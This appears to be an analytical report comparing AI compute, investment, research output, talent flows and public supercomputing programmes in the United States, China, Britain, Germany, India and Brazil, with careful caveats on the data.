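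At this rate, Amazon spends as much in a week as private investors put into German AI companies in 2025. The four companies' expected total for 2026 is more than twice global private AI investment in 2025. These comparisons mix different years and kinds of spending, but the gap is so large that using more comparable figures would hardly change the picture.

The spending has grown fast. In late 2025 the same companies expected to spend a little over $380 billion that year, according to Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*, which relays a CNBC report. Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion of that. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 spending at more than $150 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own forecast and is probably an error.

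Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double the earlier 0.7%. This is a larger share than private investment in AI companies had in 2025. The figure includes computing infrastructure unrelated to AI, but AI accounts for most of the rise.

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of their profits from advertising, software and online shopping. No British, German, Indian or Brazilian company has comparable profits, which helps explain why the ownership of chips is so concentrated. But Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. The hyperscalers have turned to lenders. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle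 sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Borrowing on this scale is an advantage few other companies have, but it means the lead now depends partly on lenders' confidence. If that confidence fell sharply, American spending would slow, though smaller developers elsewhere would probably suffer at least as much.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so it appears in their accounts as a yearly bill. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, estimates OpenAI's 2025 bill at $16.3 billion. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* reports a similar figure from leaked accounts, which show that OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17.2 billion that year for cloud services and research support.

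The best figure for Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure comes from the prospectus for its planned share sale. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts it at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure and slightly above the $6.8 billion that Stanford HAI reports.

OpenAI's compute bill was larger than the combined private AI investment of Britain, India and Germany in 2025 ($13.9 billion), and larger than China's. Anthropic's compute bill was larger than Britain's private AI investment. A country's investment also has to pay for salaries, offices and marketing at hundreds of companies, most of which never train a large model.

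Spending on compute is rising steeply. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than private investors put into AI companies in all countries outside the United States and China combined in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. A company that only wanted to run existing models would need to spend far less.

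Plans for later years are much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes an OpenAI presentation that projects $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Even if its revenue grows almost tenfold, OpenAI would need $278 billion more than it takes in. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion in the coming year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity is available, so the $518 billion is more likely a total for several years.

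Adding these sums to private investment or to the hyperscalers' capital spending could count the same dollar up to three times. For example, an investor buys shares in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Microsoft for cloud time, and Microsoft uses the income to buy chips. Developers can also pay for cloud time with revenue from customers, which is growing too. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Investment data exclude this revenue, so they increasingly understate what the leading developers can spend.

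### Public grants and contracts

Governments also fund AI directly. Stanford HAI searched American federal records and found about $20.4 billion in AI-related awards between 2013 and 2024. Grants made up $15.9 billion and ordinary contracts $3.9 billion. The remaining $0.65 billion came through "other transaction agreements", which free an agency from many of the usual purchasing rules.

In 2024, about four-fifths of the grant money came from the National Science Foundation and the health department, which fund research at universities and hospitals. The Department of Defense supplied 74% of the money for contracts and other transaction agreements, which agencies mostly use to buy products and services.

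Public spending on AI is small compared with private investment. Federal awards for AI came to about $5.9 billion in 2024, while private investors put roughly $110 billion into American AI companies. The median grant was $304,000. Public money at that scale can support a great deal of research but cannot pay for a frontier model, so even in the United States, companies and their investors mostly decide which frontier models to build.

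Stanford HAI counts only contracts for Europe because comparable grant records are not available. British public bodies awarded $1.6 billion in AI-related contracts over the same twelve years, and German ones $505 million. The American total is 13 times the British one, but more than three-quarters of it is grants. In ordinary contracts, the United States awarded about 2.5 times as much as Britain but less per head, about $11 against $23.

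That result is no more reliable. Many European contracts are framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for purchases over several years, and the records often give that maximum instead of the amount spent. The American data record money that agencies have committed. The European figures are too low because they leave out grants and too high because they count maximum budgets, and these records don't show which error is larger.

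Even Britain and Germany are not fully comparable. The German figure comes from the European Union's journal of public tenders, which mainly carries larger contracts, while the British one also draws on several national databases. Better records may explain part of Britain's threefold lead. The data do support an upward trend within each country. Germany awarded 40% of its twelve-year total in 2024 alone, and Britain 28%.

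Stanford HAI's count of public spending does not cover India or Brazil, so neither has a comparable figure. Their national programme budgets are not equivalent, because they record planned spending over several years. The Rio Times reports that Brazil has committed 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, to AI through 2028. *Brazil Announces $444M AI Investment Plan* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports an August 2026 announcement of 2.3 billion reais, but does not make clear whether this is part of the larger sum. Spread over five years, the $4 billion would come to about $0.8 billion a year, close to the upper limit for private AI investment in Brazil in 2025.

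## Papers, models and researchers

Measured by number of papers, AI research is less concentrated than chips or money, as one would expect given that publishing a paper costs far less than training a frontier model. India published about as many AI papers as the United States in 2024. However, the United States leads in the most-cited papers, and its lead in models is far larger.

### Papers and citations

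Stanford HAI counts AI papers using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and a program that sorts them by topic. Its count for 2024 was about 258,000 publications, two and a half times as many as in 2013. China had 17.8%, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.2%, so Brazil's share is at most 1.2% unless many Brazilian papers lack an address.

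Another 39% of the papers had no known country, usually because the catalogue lacked the authors' institutions. This group is about 150 times as large as India's lead over the United States, so the data can't show which country published more. The unknown share jumped in 2024, probably because the catalogue's records changed. The American share fell by three percentage points that year, and missing institutional data may explain some of the decline. The count also covers only English-language publications, so it probably understates China's output.

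American papers received 12.6% of citations, well above their share of publications. The gap between the United States and India is much wider among the most-cited papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an author at an institution in the United States, 41 in China, 9 in Britain, 8 in Germany and 4 in India. A paper counts once for each country where any of its authors work, so the ten places that Stanford HAI lists share 155 credits for 100 papers. India's four could therefore include papers with only one author in twenty working in India.

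The American count has fallen every year since 2021, when it was 64. China's rose from 33 over the same period, but nearly all of the rise came in 2024. Figures for a single year are not very reliable, since Australia's count went from 2 papers to 14 in one year.

Open-source software shows a similar pattern. India has 5.2% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that at least ten users have starred (bookmarked), compared with 31.7% for the United States. American projects have 12 times as many stars in total as Indian ones. India produces a good deal of AI research and code, but much less of the most cited research and most used code.

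### Counting models

Epoch AI lists models as notable for their performance, historical importance or citations. In the version of the list that Stanford HAI used, the United States had 50 notable models for 2025, China 30, South Korea 5, and the United Kingdom and France 1 each. Those two were the only European models, so Germany apparently had none.

These counts change as Epoch AI adds models. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the survey's web edition, lists 59 models for the United States and 35 for China. The ratio between the two countries is about the same in both editions, but a country with one model could easily double its total at the next update.

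A broader count from Epoch AI's data, which includes smaller and less prominent models, lists 1,618 models from the United States by the end of 2025, 849 from China and 229 from the United Kingdom. South Asia had 21, mostly from India, and Latin America had 2. Stanford HAI considers the figures for South Asia and Latin America conservative because developers there document their models less systematically. The count omits all the small language models made for sub-Saharan Africa and may also miss models from the Indian and Brazilian national programmes. Still, Latin America would need about 800 more models to reach half the American total.

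| Country | Share of AI papers, 2024 | Credits in the 100 most-cited papers, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 | All recorded models to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.3% | 46 | 50 | 1,618 |
| China | 17.8% | 41 | 30 | 849 |
| United Kingdom | Gap; part of Europe's 11.1% | 9 | 1 | 229 |
| Germany | Gap; part of Europe's 11.1% | 8 | Apparently 0 | At most 125 |
| India | 7.6% | 4 | Not listed | At most 21 |
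| Brazil | At most 1.2% | Not listed | Not listed | At most 2 |

Canada ranks fifth with 125 models, behind the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France. Germany is not in the top five, so the last column lists it as having at most 125.

### A London laboratory with an American owner

Britain has only one notable model in the count, which looks odd because Google DeepMind has its head office there. This is partly due to how the data assign models to countries. Stanford HAI credits a country if at least one author of the paper introducing a model works at an institution there, so a model from a team in London and California should count once for Britain and once for the United States. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses the same database but divides a multinational model's training compute equally between its countries, so each would get half. Stanford HAI's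 ranking of organisations puts all of DeepMind's work under Google.

Google had 12 notable models in 2025. Britain had one in total, so at least 11 of Google's were not credited to Britain. If the paper for each of the 12 had listed a London researcher as an author, Britain would have had at least 12 models and ranked third, ahead of South Korea. The British figure is therefore probably a poor measure of how much frontier work happens in London.

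Even if these models were credited to Britain, Google would still decide what to train and where its teams work. Britain has the laboratory's jobs and expertise, which is more than a count of one model suggests but much less than it would have if the laboratory's owner were also British.

### From universities to companies

Universities used to produce many of the field's landmark models. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the current boom in 2012, came from the University of Toronto. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came mostly from researchers at Google in 2017. Companies' share of notable models has grown steadily over the past decade. In 2025, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI could classify, or 91.6%. Universities working alone produced one, and collaborations between companies and universities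 produced five.

Since 2014 Google has produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the leading universities, have produced 26 each. Oxford, with 17, is the only British organisation in the top twenty, and none of the twenty is from Germany, India or Brazil.

Cost is the most likely reason for the shift, since few universities could afford as much computing power as OpenAI or Anthropic. It also helps explain why papers and models are distributed so differently across countries. Universities still produce 68% of AI papers with a known affiliation, so a country with many academics and few rich technology companies can publish a lot without training a frontier model.

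Companies also disclose less than they used to. Industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, even as its share of notable models grew. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Publication counts therefore omit a growing part of what the leading developers know, and may overstate how close a country with an excellent publication record is to the frontier.

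### Does compute produce breakthroughs?

Compute may also affect who makes scientific discoveries with AI. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) looked for this link across 27 fields of science. They searched Scopus, a large index of publications, for 203 AI terms and found 5.2 million publications from 2000 to 2024. They also searched acknowledgements for words such as "supercomputer" and found 227,800 publications reporting research that had used one. Only 25,160 papers were in both groups.

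The researchers checked the second search against the full text of papers by supercomputer users in Strasbourg and Turin. It had found 62–70% of the papers that used a supercomputer, with no false matches. The AI search is looser. Its terms include "image processing" and "virtual reality", and it finds more than 600,000 AI publications in 2024, over twice Stanford HAI's total. The main result was somewhat weaker but still held with narrower lists of terms.

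Bianchini and colleagues define a breakthrough as a paper that is both highly cited and novel. A highly cited paper is in the top 1% for its field and year, and a novel one introduces a term that at least five later publications use within five years. Among highly cited papers, they estimated the chance of novelty after adjusting for the authors' earlier citations, team size, journal, country and other factors. The chance was about 5% for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7–8% for those that used one of them, and 16% for those that used both. If the gains from AI and supercomputers had just added up, the last figure would have been about 10%.

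The researchers also measured how unequally countries share supercomputing capacity, using the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines. Their measure is the mean log deviation:

$$\text{MLD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\left(\frac{\mu}{y_i}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of countries, *y* is each country's capacity and *μ* is the average capacity. Suppose three countries have 1, 2 and 9 units. The average is 4, so the three logarithms are ln(4/1) = 1.39, ln(4/2) = 0.69 and ln(4/9) = −0.81. Their average is 0.42. If each country had 4 units, the result would be 0, which means perfect equality.

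The measure is very sensitive to countries with little capacity. If half a unit moved from the smallest country to the largest, the result would rise from 0.42 to 0.64. It also can't include a country with no capacity, because the formula would divide by zero. If a fourth country bought its first supercomputer, with a capacity of 0.1 units, the result would rise to 0.96, even though more countries now had one. The share held by the leading countries is easier to interpret. The top 5% of countries on the list had 58% of its capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023.

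Bianchini and colleagues applied the same measure to publications. Inequality between countries has risen sharply over the past decade for papers that use AI or supercomputers, while it has stayed level or fallen slightly for research as a whole. They also found that countries with more total listed capacity from 1995 to 2024 had more breakthrough papers that used both AI and supercomputers from 2017 to 2024. The European Union as a whole did well, although it has under 5% of the world's AI compute.

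This correlation doesn't show that compute caused the breakthroughs, as the researchers acknowledge. Strong scientists and elite universities may adopt new tools earlier, and governments may build supercomputers where strong scientists already work. The comparison also uses national totals, and large, rich countries tend to have more machines and more good papers whether or not one leads to the other.

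Two features of the comparison make a link more likely to appear. It counts only papers that acknowledge a supercomputer, and countries with many supercomputers will naturally produce more of these. It also leaves out countries that had no breakthrough paper of this kind, including any whose governments bought supercomputers.

The results by region are a further reason for caution. The extra gain from combining AI with a supercomputer was statistically significant in the United States and, more weakly, in the European Union. It was not significant in China or in the rest of the world, which would include India and Brazil. The estimate for the rest of the world is large but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. A better test would be to give supercomputer time to some qualified applicants by lottery and compare their later papers with those of the applicants who lost.

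Even a causal result would apply mainly to public science, because the study's definition of a supercomputer excludes commercial cloud services, which many AI companies use. Only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged a supercomputer, so most published AI research apparently still runs on modest machines. This benefits universities in India and Brazil, but it doesn't help them build a frontier model.

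### Where researchers live

Researchers are more widely spread than chips. The data firm Zeki identifies leading AI authors and inventors outside China from their papers, code, datasets and models. The table shows Stanford HAI's figures from Zeki, with rates for India and Brazil calculated from their populations.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Share with a PhD | Net flow, 2025 (people per month) |
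|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 42% | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | 3.5 | 19% | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | 26% | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | 51% | +5.2 |
| Brazil | 11,100 | 5.2 | 18% | −3.6 |

The United States has about 42% of the researchers identified in the 21 countries listed, but between 80% and 88% of the AI compute outside China, depending on whether the estimate uses customs records or known clusters. Germany has nearly as many of these researchers per person as the United States, so a general shortage of skilled people can't explain why it trains no frontier models.

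India has more people in the data than Germany or Britain, but fewer of them have PhDs. The percentages imply about 17,600 PhD holders in Britain, 12,500 in Germany and 9,300 in India. A PhD is a crude sign of research ability, and the records often lack a standard degree, especially for Brazil.

### Fewer arrivals in the United States

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. Arrivals still exceed departures, but the net gain fell from about 325 people a month at its peak in 2022 to 26. The data come from Zeki, which finds people through their published work, so it may record recent moves late, which would exaggerate the latest drop.

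A fall in arrivals changes the number of researchers in the United States only slowly, because even at their peak, yearly arrivals equalled less than 2% of the researchers now in the country. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) find that American strength in AI has endured and is built on Chinese talent. The United States can keep much of its lead for years if the researchers already there stay.

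Other data suggest that their numbers may be falling. *Talent in, Talent out*, a study by Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni for the think tank interface, used online profiles of 1.6 million technical AI professionals. It found that by September 2025 more were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. The share of America's AI workforce with a first degree from China fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in about a year. In September 2025 the American government announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee came too late to explain these figures, but it could reduce later arrivals.

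### India, Brazil, Germany and Britain

Several accounts describe India as turning from an exporter of AI talent into an importer. Zeki's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent*, a press release, predicted that the change would come in 2025, and the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's survey describes it as under way. Yet the survey's research chapter, which also uses Zeki's data, shows India with the largest net loss of any listed country in 2025, about 200 people. The two chapters agree only on the direction of change. India's losses have shrunk sharply, but it still loses more AI talent than it gains.

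The improvement may also come more from people staying in India than from people returning. Movement between countries has slowed in both directions, and the United States, long the main destination for Indian researchers, now takes far fewer newcomers. But Pal and colleagues find that the Indian-trained share of America's AI workforce rose from 15.6% to 19.0%, so the older pattern of migration to the United States has not disappeared. Their data cover a much wider group than Zeki's, including software developers.

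LinkedIn profiles also suggest that India lost a net 1.28 AI professionals per 10,000 members in 2025. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI site, warns that the network covers less than 40% of India's workforce and that members report their own skills.

Brazil loses fewer AI authors and inventors than India but about the same proportion, roughly 0.4% a year. In LinkedIn's figures, arrivals and departures nearly balance. Neither source shows whether the people who leave are the ones best able to train others or start companies, which would matter more to a small research community than how many leave.

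Britain gains researchers in both Zeki's and LinkedIn's data. Semafor's *US losing edge in AI talent pool, reports say* reports that London is becoming a centre for AI safety, helped by Google DeepMind's presence. Germany has a small loss in Zeki's data but a gain in LinkedIn's. The size of that gain is uncertain because one chart in Stanford HAI's chapter on the economy puts it at 0.17 per 10,000 members and another appears to put it at 1.09.

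Pal and colleagues are more positive about Germany. They count over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers there and find that the country is catching up with Britain. The share of its AI workforce with a German degree rose from 46% to 49.8% in a year. Their total is about a third of Zeki's because they classify people by job and Zeki by published work, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

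Some of the yearly changes in the interface data are hard to believe. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports that Italy's AI research and engineering workforce more than doubled while France's fell by 45%, and notes that the method may explain some of these changes. A national workforce rarely changes that fast, so reclassification may also explain part of Germany's gains.

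Zeki and interface both leave China out of their country comparisons, so evidence on China's researchers has to come from other sources. According to a Hoover Institution paper cited by Semafor, more than half of the researchers named on papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had never left China to study or work.

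## National AI programmes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany

Britain and Germany have many AI researchers for their size but little compute, and both governments have bought supercomputers to narrow the gap. The American government has also bought supercomputers, even though American companies own most of the world's AI chips, because universities that can't afford to rent those chips get little use from them. In all three countries, governments and companies have announced far larger sums than they have spent, and some of the best-known machines haven't been built yet.

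### Stargate

Stargate, the best-known private AI construction project in the United States, is a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build a chain of data centres. It was launched at the White House in January 2025. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* gives its headline value as $500 billion.

The first site is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts it at 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, with 824 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion. Builders began clearing land in mid-2024, and the first of eight buildings was running about 16 months later.

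The evidence for the last two buildings is weaker than for the rest. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six, which Epoch AI counts as 764,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes the last two were ready by November because an earlier building took about seven months to finish from the same stage of construction.

NVIDIA says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, at Abilene and ran it for users there on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. These have the computing power of roughly 250,000 H100s, about a quarter of the site's present capacity.

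Much of the rest of Stargate is still under construction. Two more Texas sites had no computers running in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents for one, at a cost of $53 billion, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) projects 2.5 million for the other, at $32.5 billion. Such projections can change quickly. In the spring, Epoch AI expected 4.2 million at Shackelford.

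OpenAI and Oracle have also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to about 2 gigawatts. TechRadar, relaying a Bloomberg report, mentions financing trouble and delays in getting power. Microsoft then took an adjacent 900-megawatt site, so the change affected which American company would get the capacity more than whether it would be built.

The largest AI data centre by Epoch AI's count is not Abilene but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its users include SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceXAI had the first chips running less than eight months after it began clearing land, partly because it installed its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

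These figures come from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size could easily reverse the ranking of Colossus 2 and Abilene, but it would not bring either near the size of a public supercomputer.

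### Why American academics are short of compute

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

The main reason is cost. Abilene's estimated capital cost is about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the median federal AI grant of $304,000 would buy about ten, with nothing left for electricity, technicians or students' pay. Renting avoids the upfront cost, but researchers have to keep paying for as long as their experiments run.

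Research money is also becoming more concentrated. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation (NSF) spent about as much in fiscal year 2025 as in 2024 but made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. Research spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. A laboratory at a rich university may have its own cluster, while an equally good one in Wyoming has to apply for time on another institution's cluster.

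Shared national computers help poorer universities less than one might hope. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time. They may have had more projects that needed the computers, but applying also takes staff and free time, which poorer universities lack.

It is harder to say how much this holds back research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that companies dominate the work that uses the most computing power on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. It also finds that institutions, especially companies, tend to publish more when they have more total computing power, but that the number of GPUs alone is a poor guide to how much they publish. This is only a correlation, but it suggests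 that a university with many old GPUs is worse off than its chip count implies.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the American government's main attempt to give academics more compute. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024. Researchers submit project proposals, and successful applicants receive time on existing public supercomputers or access to resources that companies have donated.

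CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the NAIRR pilot's initial capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Nearly nine-tenths of that came from one machine, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. Many of the systems were also used for other scientific work. The computing time NAIRR had granted to AI projects by June 2024 totalled about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which CSET considered enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. No single project could have used all of it. NAIRR has since added other machines, so the estimate does not reflect its current capacity.

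*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If they had all shared the original capacity at once, each would have had between five and six H100s, slightly more than the four GPUs in the survey.

The projects suit this scale, since an academic group can learn a good deal about what models fail at without the means to train a leading one. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one of them, KnotGym at Cornell University, which tests whether AI systems can tie and untie knots in a simulated rope. The models managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex.

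In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply compute, and train users. The award does not buy a large new computer. NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, but it will mostly pay for their coordination and training, and expects states, universities, companies and donors to supply the computers.

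### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and put the Department of Energy in charge. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the $1 trillion that the United States spends on research and development each year.

Most of the money for the Genesis Mission has only been promised so far. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Congress has not yet passed a 2027 budget for the mission. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow at most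 $467.8 million for work related to Genesis.

Grants to research teams are further along. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the department had allocated $250 million of a planned $293 million by the summer. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. More than 5,000 teams applied, and 297 projects have started, a success rate of about 6%.

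The first new machine is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its operator, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, lists more than 4,000 AMD GPUs with a peak of 20 exaflops (20 quintillion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic. Lux is therefore equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying customers, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months. That minimum would occupy about 40 of the machine's 500 nodes for the full six months, far more than most university groups need or could pay for.

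In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two larger machines for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Equinox with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* gave 2026 as the delivery date for Equinox. In mid-2026, Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as in the planning stages.

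In July, Argonne asked companies how they might help build and pay for a centre with 100,000 GPUs. Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money. The laboratory, chip supplier and number of chips match those of Solstice, so this may be the same machine under a new financial plan.

After a year, the mission has one new supercomputer, several hundred funded teams and an online platform, which the department showed in a recorded demonstration. Scientific results will take longer. The platform gives researchers access to companies' frontier models, so even the American government relies on a few firms for the models its scientists use, and it may soon rely on them for the money to house its computers.

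### The United Kingdom

Britain aims to give its researchers more public compute and to grow its own AI companies. The AI Research Resource, which serves the first aim, began as two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge. Isambard-AI cost the government £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU about as powerful as an H100, so it provides roughly 5,400 H100-equivalents. Dawn has about a thousand Intel GPUs.

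University researchers and small companies can apply to use these machines for free, and the UK AI Security Institute runs experiments on them. Early projects on Isambard-AI included software for finding prostate cancer in scans and BritLLM, a set of language models from University College London that cover Welsh and other languages of the British Isles. Like those in the American pilot, these projects are well below the scale of a frontier model.

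The public supply of computing power is not obviously worse for British academics than for American ones. Isambard-AI alone is about as large as the whole NAIRR pilot was in 2024, and it serves a country with a fifth of the population. The comparison is rough, because American researchers can also apply to several other federal supercomputers. Still, it shows that the United States stands apart because of its private compute, and that American professors don't have much of an advantage.

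British plans have changed repeatedly. The last Conservative government promised £500 million more for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew both promises, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. Less than a year later it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million, and it now aims to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Judging by Isambard-AI's size, that would mean about 110,000 H100-equivalents, a thirteenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

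The Sovereign AI Unit serves the second task. The government gave it up to £500 million to back British AI companies and help them get compute, data and customers. One of its first commitments was up to £8 million for OpenBind, a project that measures how drug molecules attach to proteins and gives the data to AI developers. This is a sensible use of a small budget, since good experimental data are scarce and Britain has the laboratories to produce them. The unit can help a company with a new idea get started, but £500 million could not keep one at the frontier for long, since Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure in five weeks of 2025.

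Britain has successful AI companies, such as Wayve in self-driving cars and Synthesia in video, but none of them trains a general-purpose frontier model. The country's strongest laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner, and Isambard-AI uses American chips in a system built by the American firm HPE.

### Germany

Germany's public supercomputer JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre near Cologne, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, each roughly equivalent to one H100. That is more than four times as many as the UK's Isambard-AI has. Chancellor Merz opened JUPITER in September 2025. Its €500 million budget includes six years of operation. EuroHPC, a joint programme through which the European Union and its members buy supercomputers, pays half, and the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest.

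Germany's JUPITER ranked fifth on the Top500 list of supercomputers in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. A Chinese machine ranked first, followed by three American public machines. The list makes Germany look closer to the frontier than it is, because it ranks machines by their performance on the high-precision arithmetic that physicists and climate scientists need, and most owners of large private AI clusters don't enter them.

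EuroHPC and German institutions each allocate half of JUPITER's computing time, in line with their funding. EuroHPC's half is open to projects from all over Europe, so a researcher in Lisbon can win time at Jülich. A researcher in Berlin can likewise win time on EuroHPC's machines in Finland or Italy. Each country gets access to more kinds of machine than it could buy alone, but Germany can't simply reserve JUPITER for a German company's model.

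So far, JUPITER's best-known results are in science. Researchers have used it to simulate a 50-qubit quantum computer, a record at the time, and to model the whole Earth's climate in cells about a kilometre across. Both simulations rely on strengths that a count in H100-equivalents does not measure, such as high-precision arithmetic and large memory.

EuroHPC has also designated "AI factories", supercomputing centres that offer start-ups computing time and expert help. JUPITER hosts one, and another, HammerHAI, is planned for Stuttgart. HPE will build the Stuttgart system, again with Nvidia chips, and puts its cost at €55 million and its peak performance for inference at more than 15 exaflops. That would be around 7,600 H100-equivalents if HPE counts 8-bit operations, and about half as many if it counts 4-bit ones, as suppliers often do for inference.

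### Gigafactories and industrial clouds

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Public money would cover part of the cost and companies would cover the rest. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest from 16 countries. The bidders said they would buy at least 3 million chips in total, at least six times as many as the plan provides for.

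The German companies Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group (which owns the supermarket chain Lidl) and the cloud firm Ionos discussed a joint bid, but could not agree and prepared to compete with each other. Competition may produce better proposals, but it also divides customers and capital in a country that already has little private AI investment.

German companies have gone ahead with smaller private projects in the meantime. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia opened an "industrial AI cloud" in Munich in early 2026. It cost about €1 billion, has up to 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and rents computing power to manufacturers who want to simulate factories, train robots or keep sensitive designs in Germany. The Schwarz Group is building an €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, which would have room for up to 100,000 GPUs.

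These projects suit the German economy, which has many engineering firms with valuable data and few large software companies. They give such firms a supplier that is subject to German and European law, including the EU AI Act. However, Germany still depends on American chips, and a carmaker that rents 500 GPUs for a few weeks does not need or pay for a frontier training run.

### What became of Aleph Alpha

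The German company Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, set out to compete with OpenAI. It trained its own language models, called Luminous, and sold them to public agencies and companies that wanted a European supplier. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding from backers including Bosch and the Schwarz Group, and German politicians celebrated it as a national champion.

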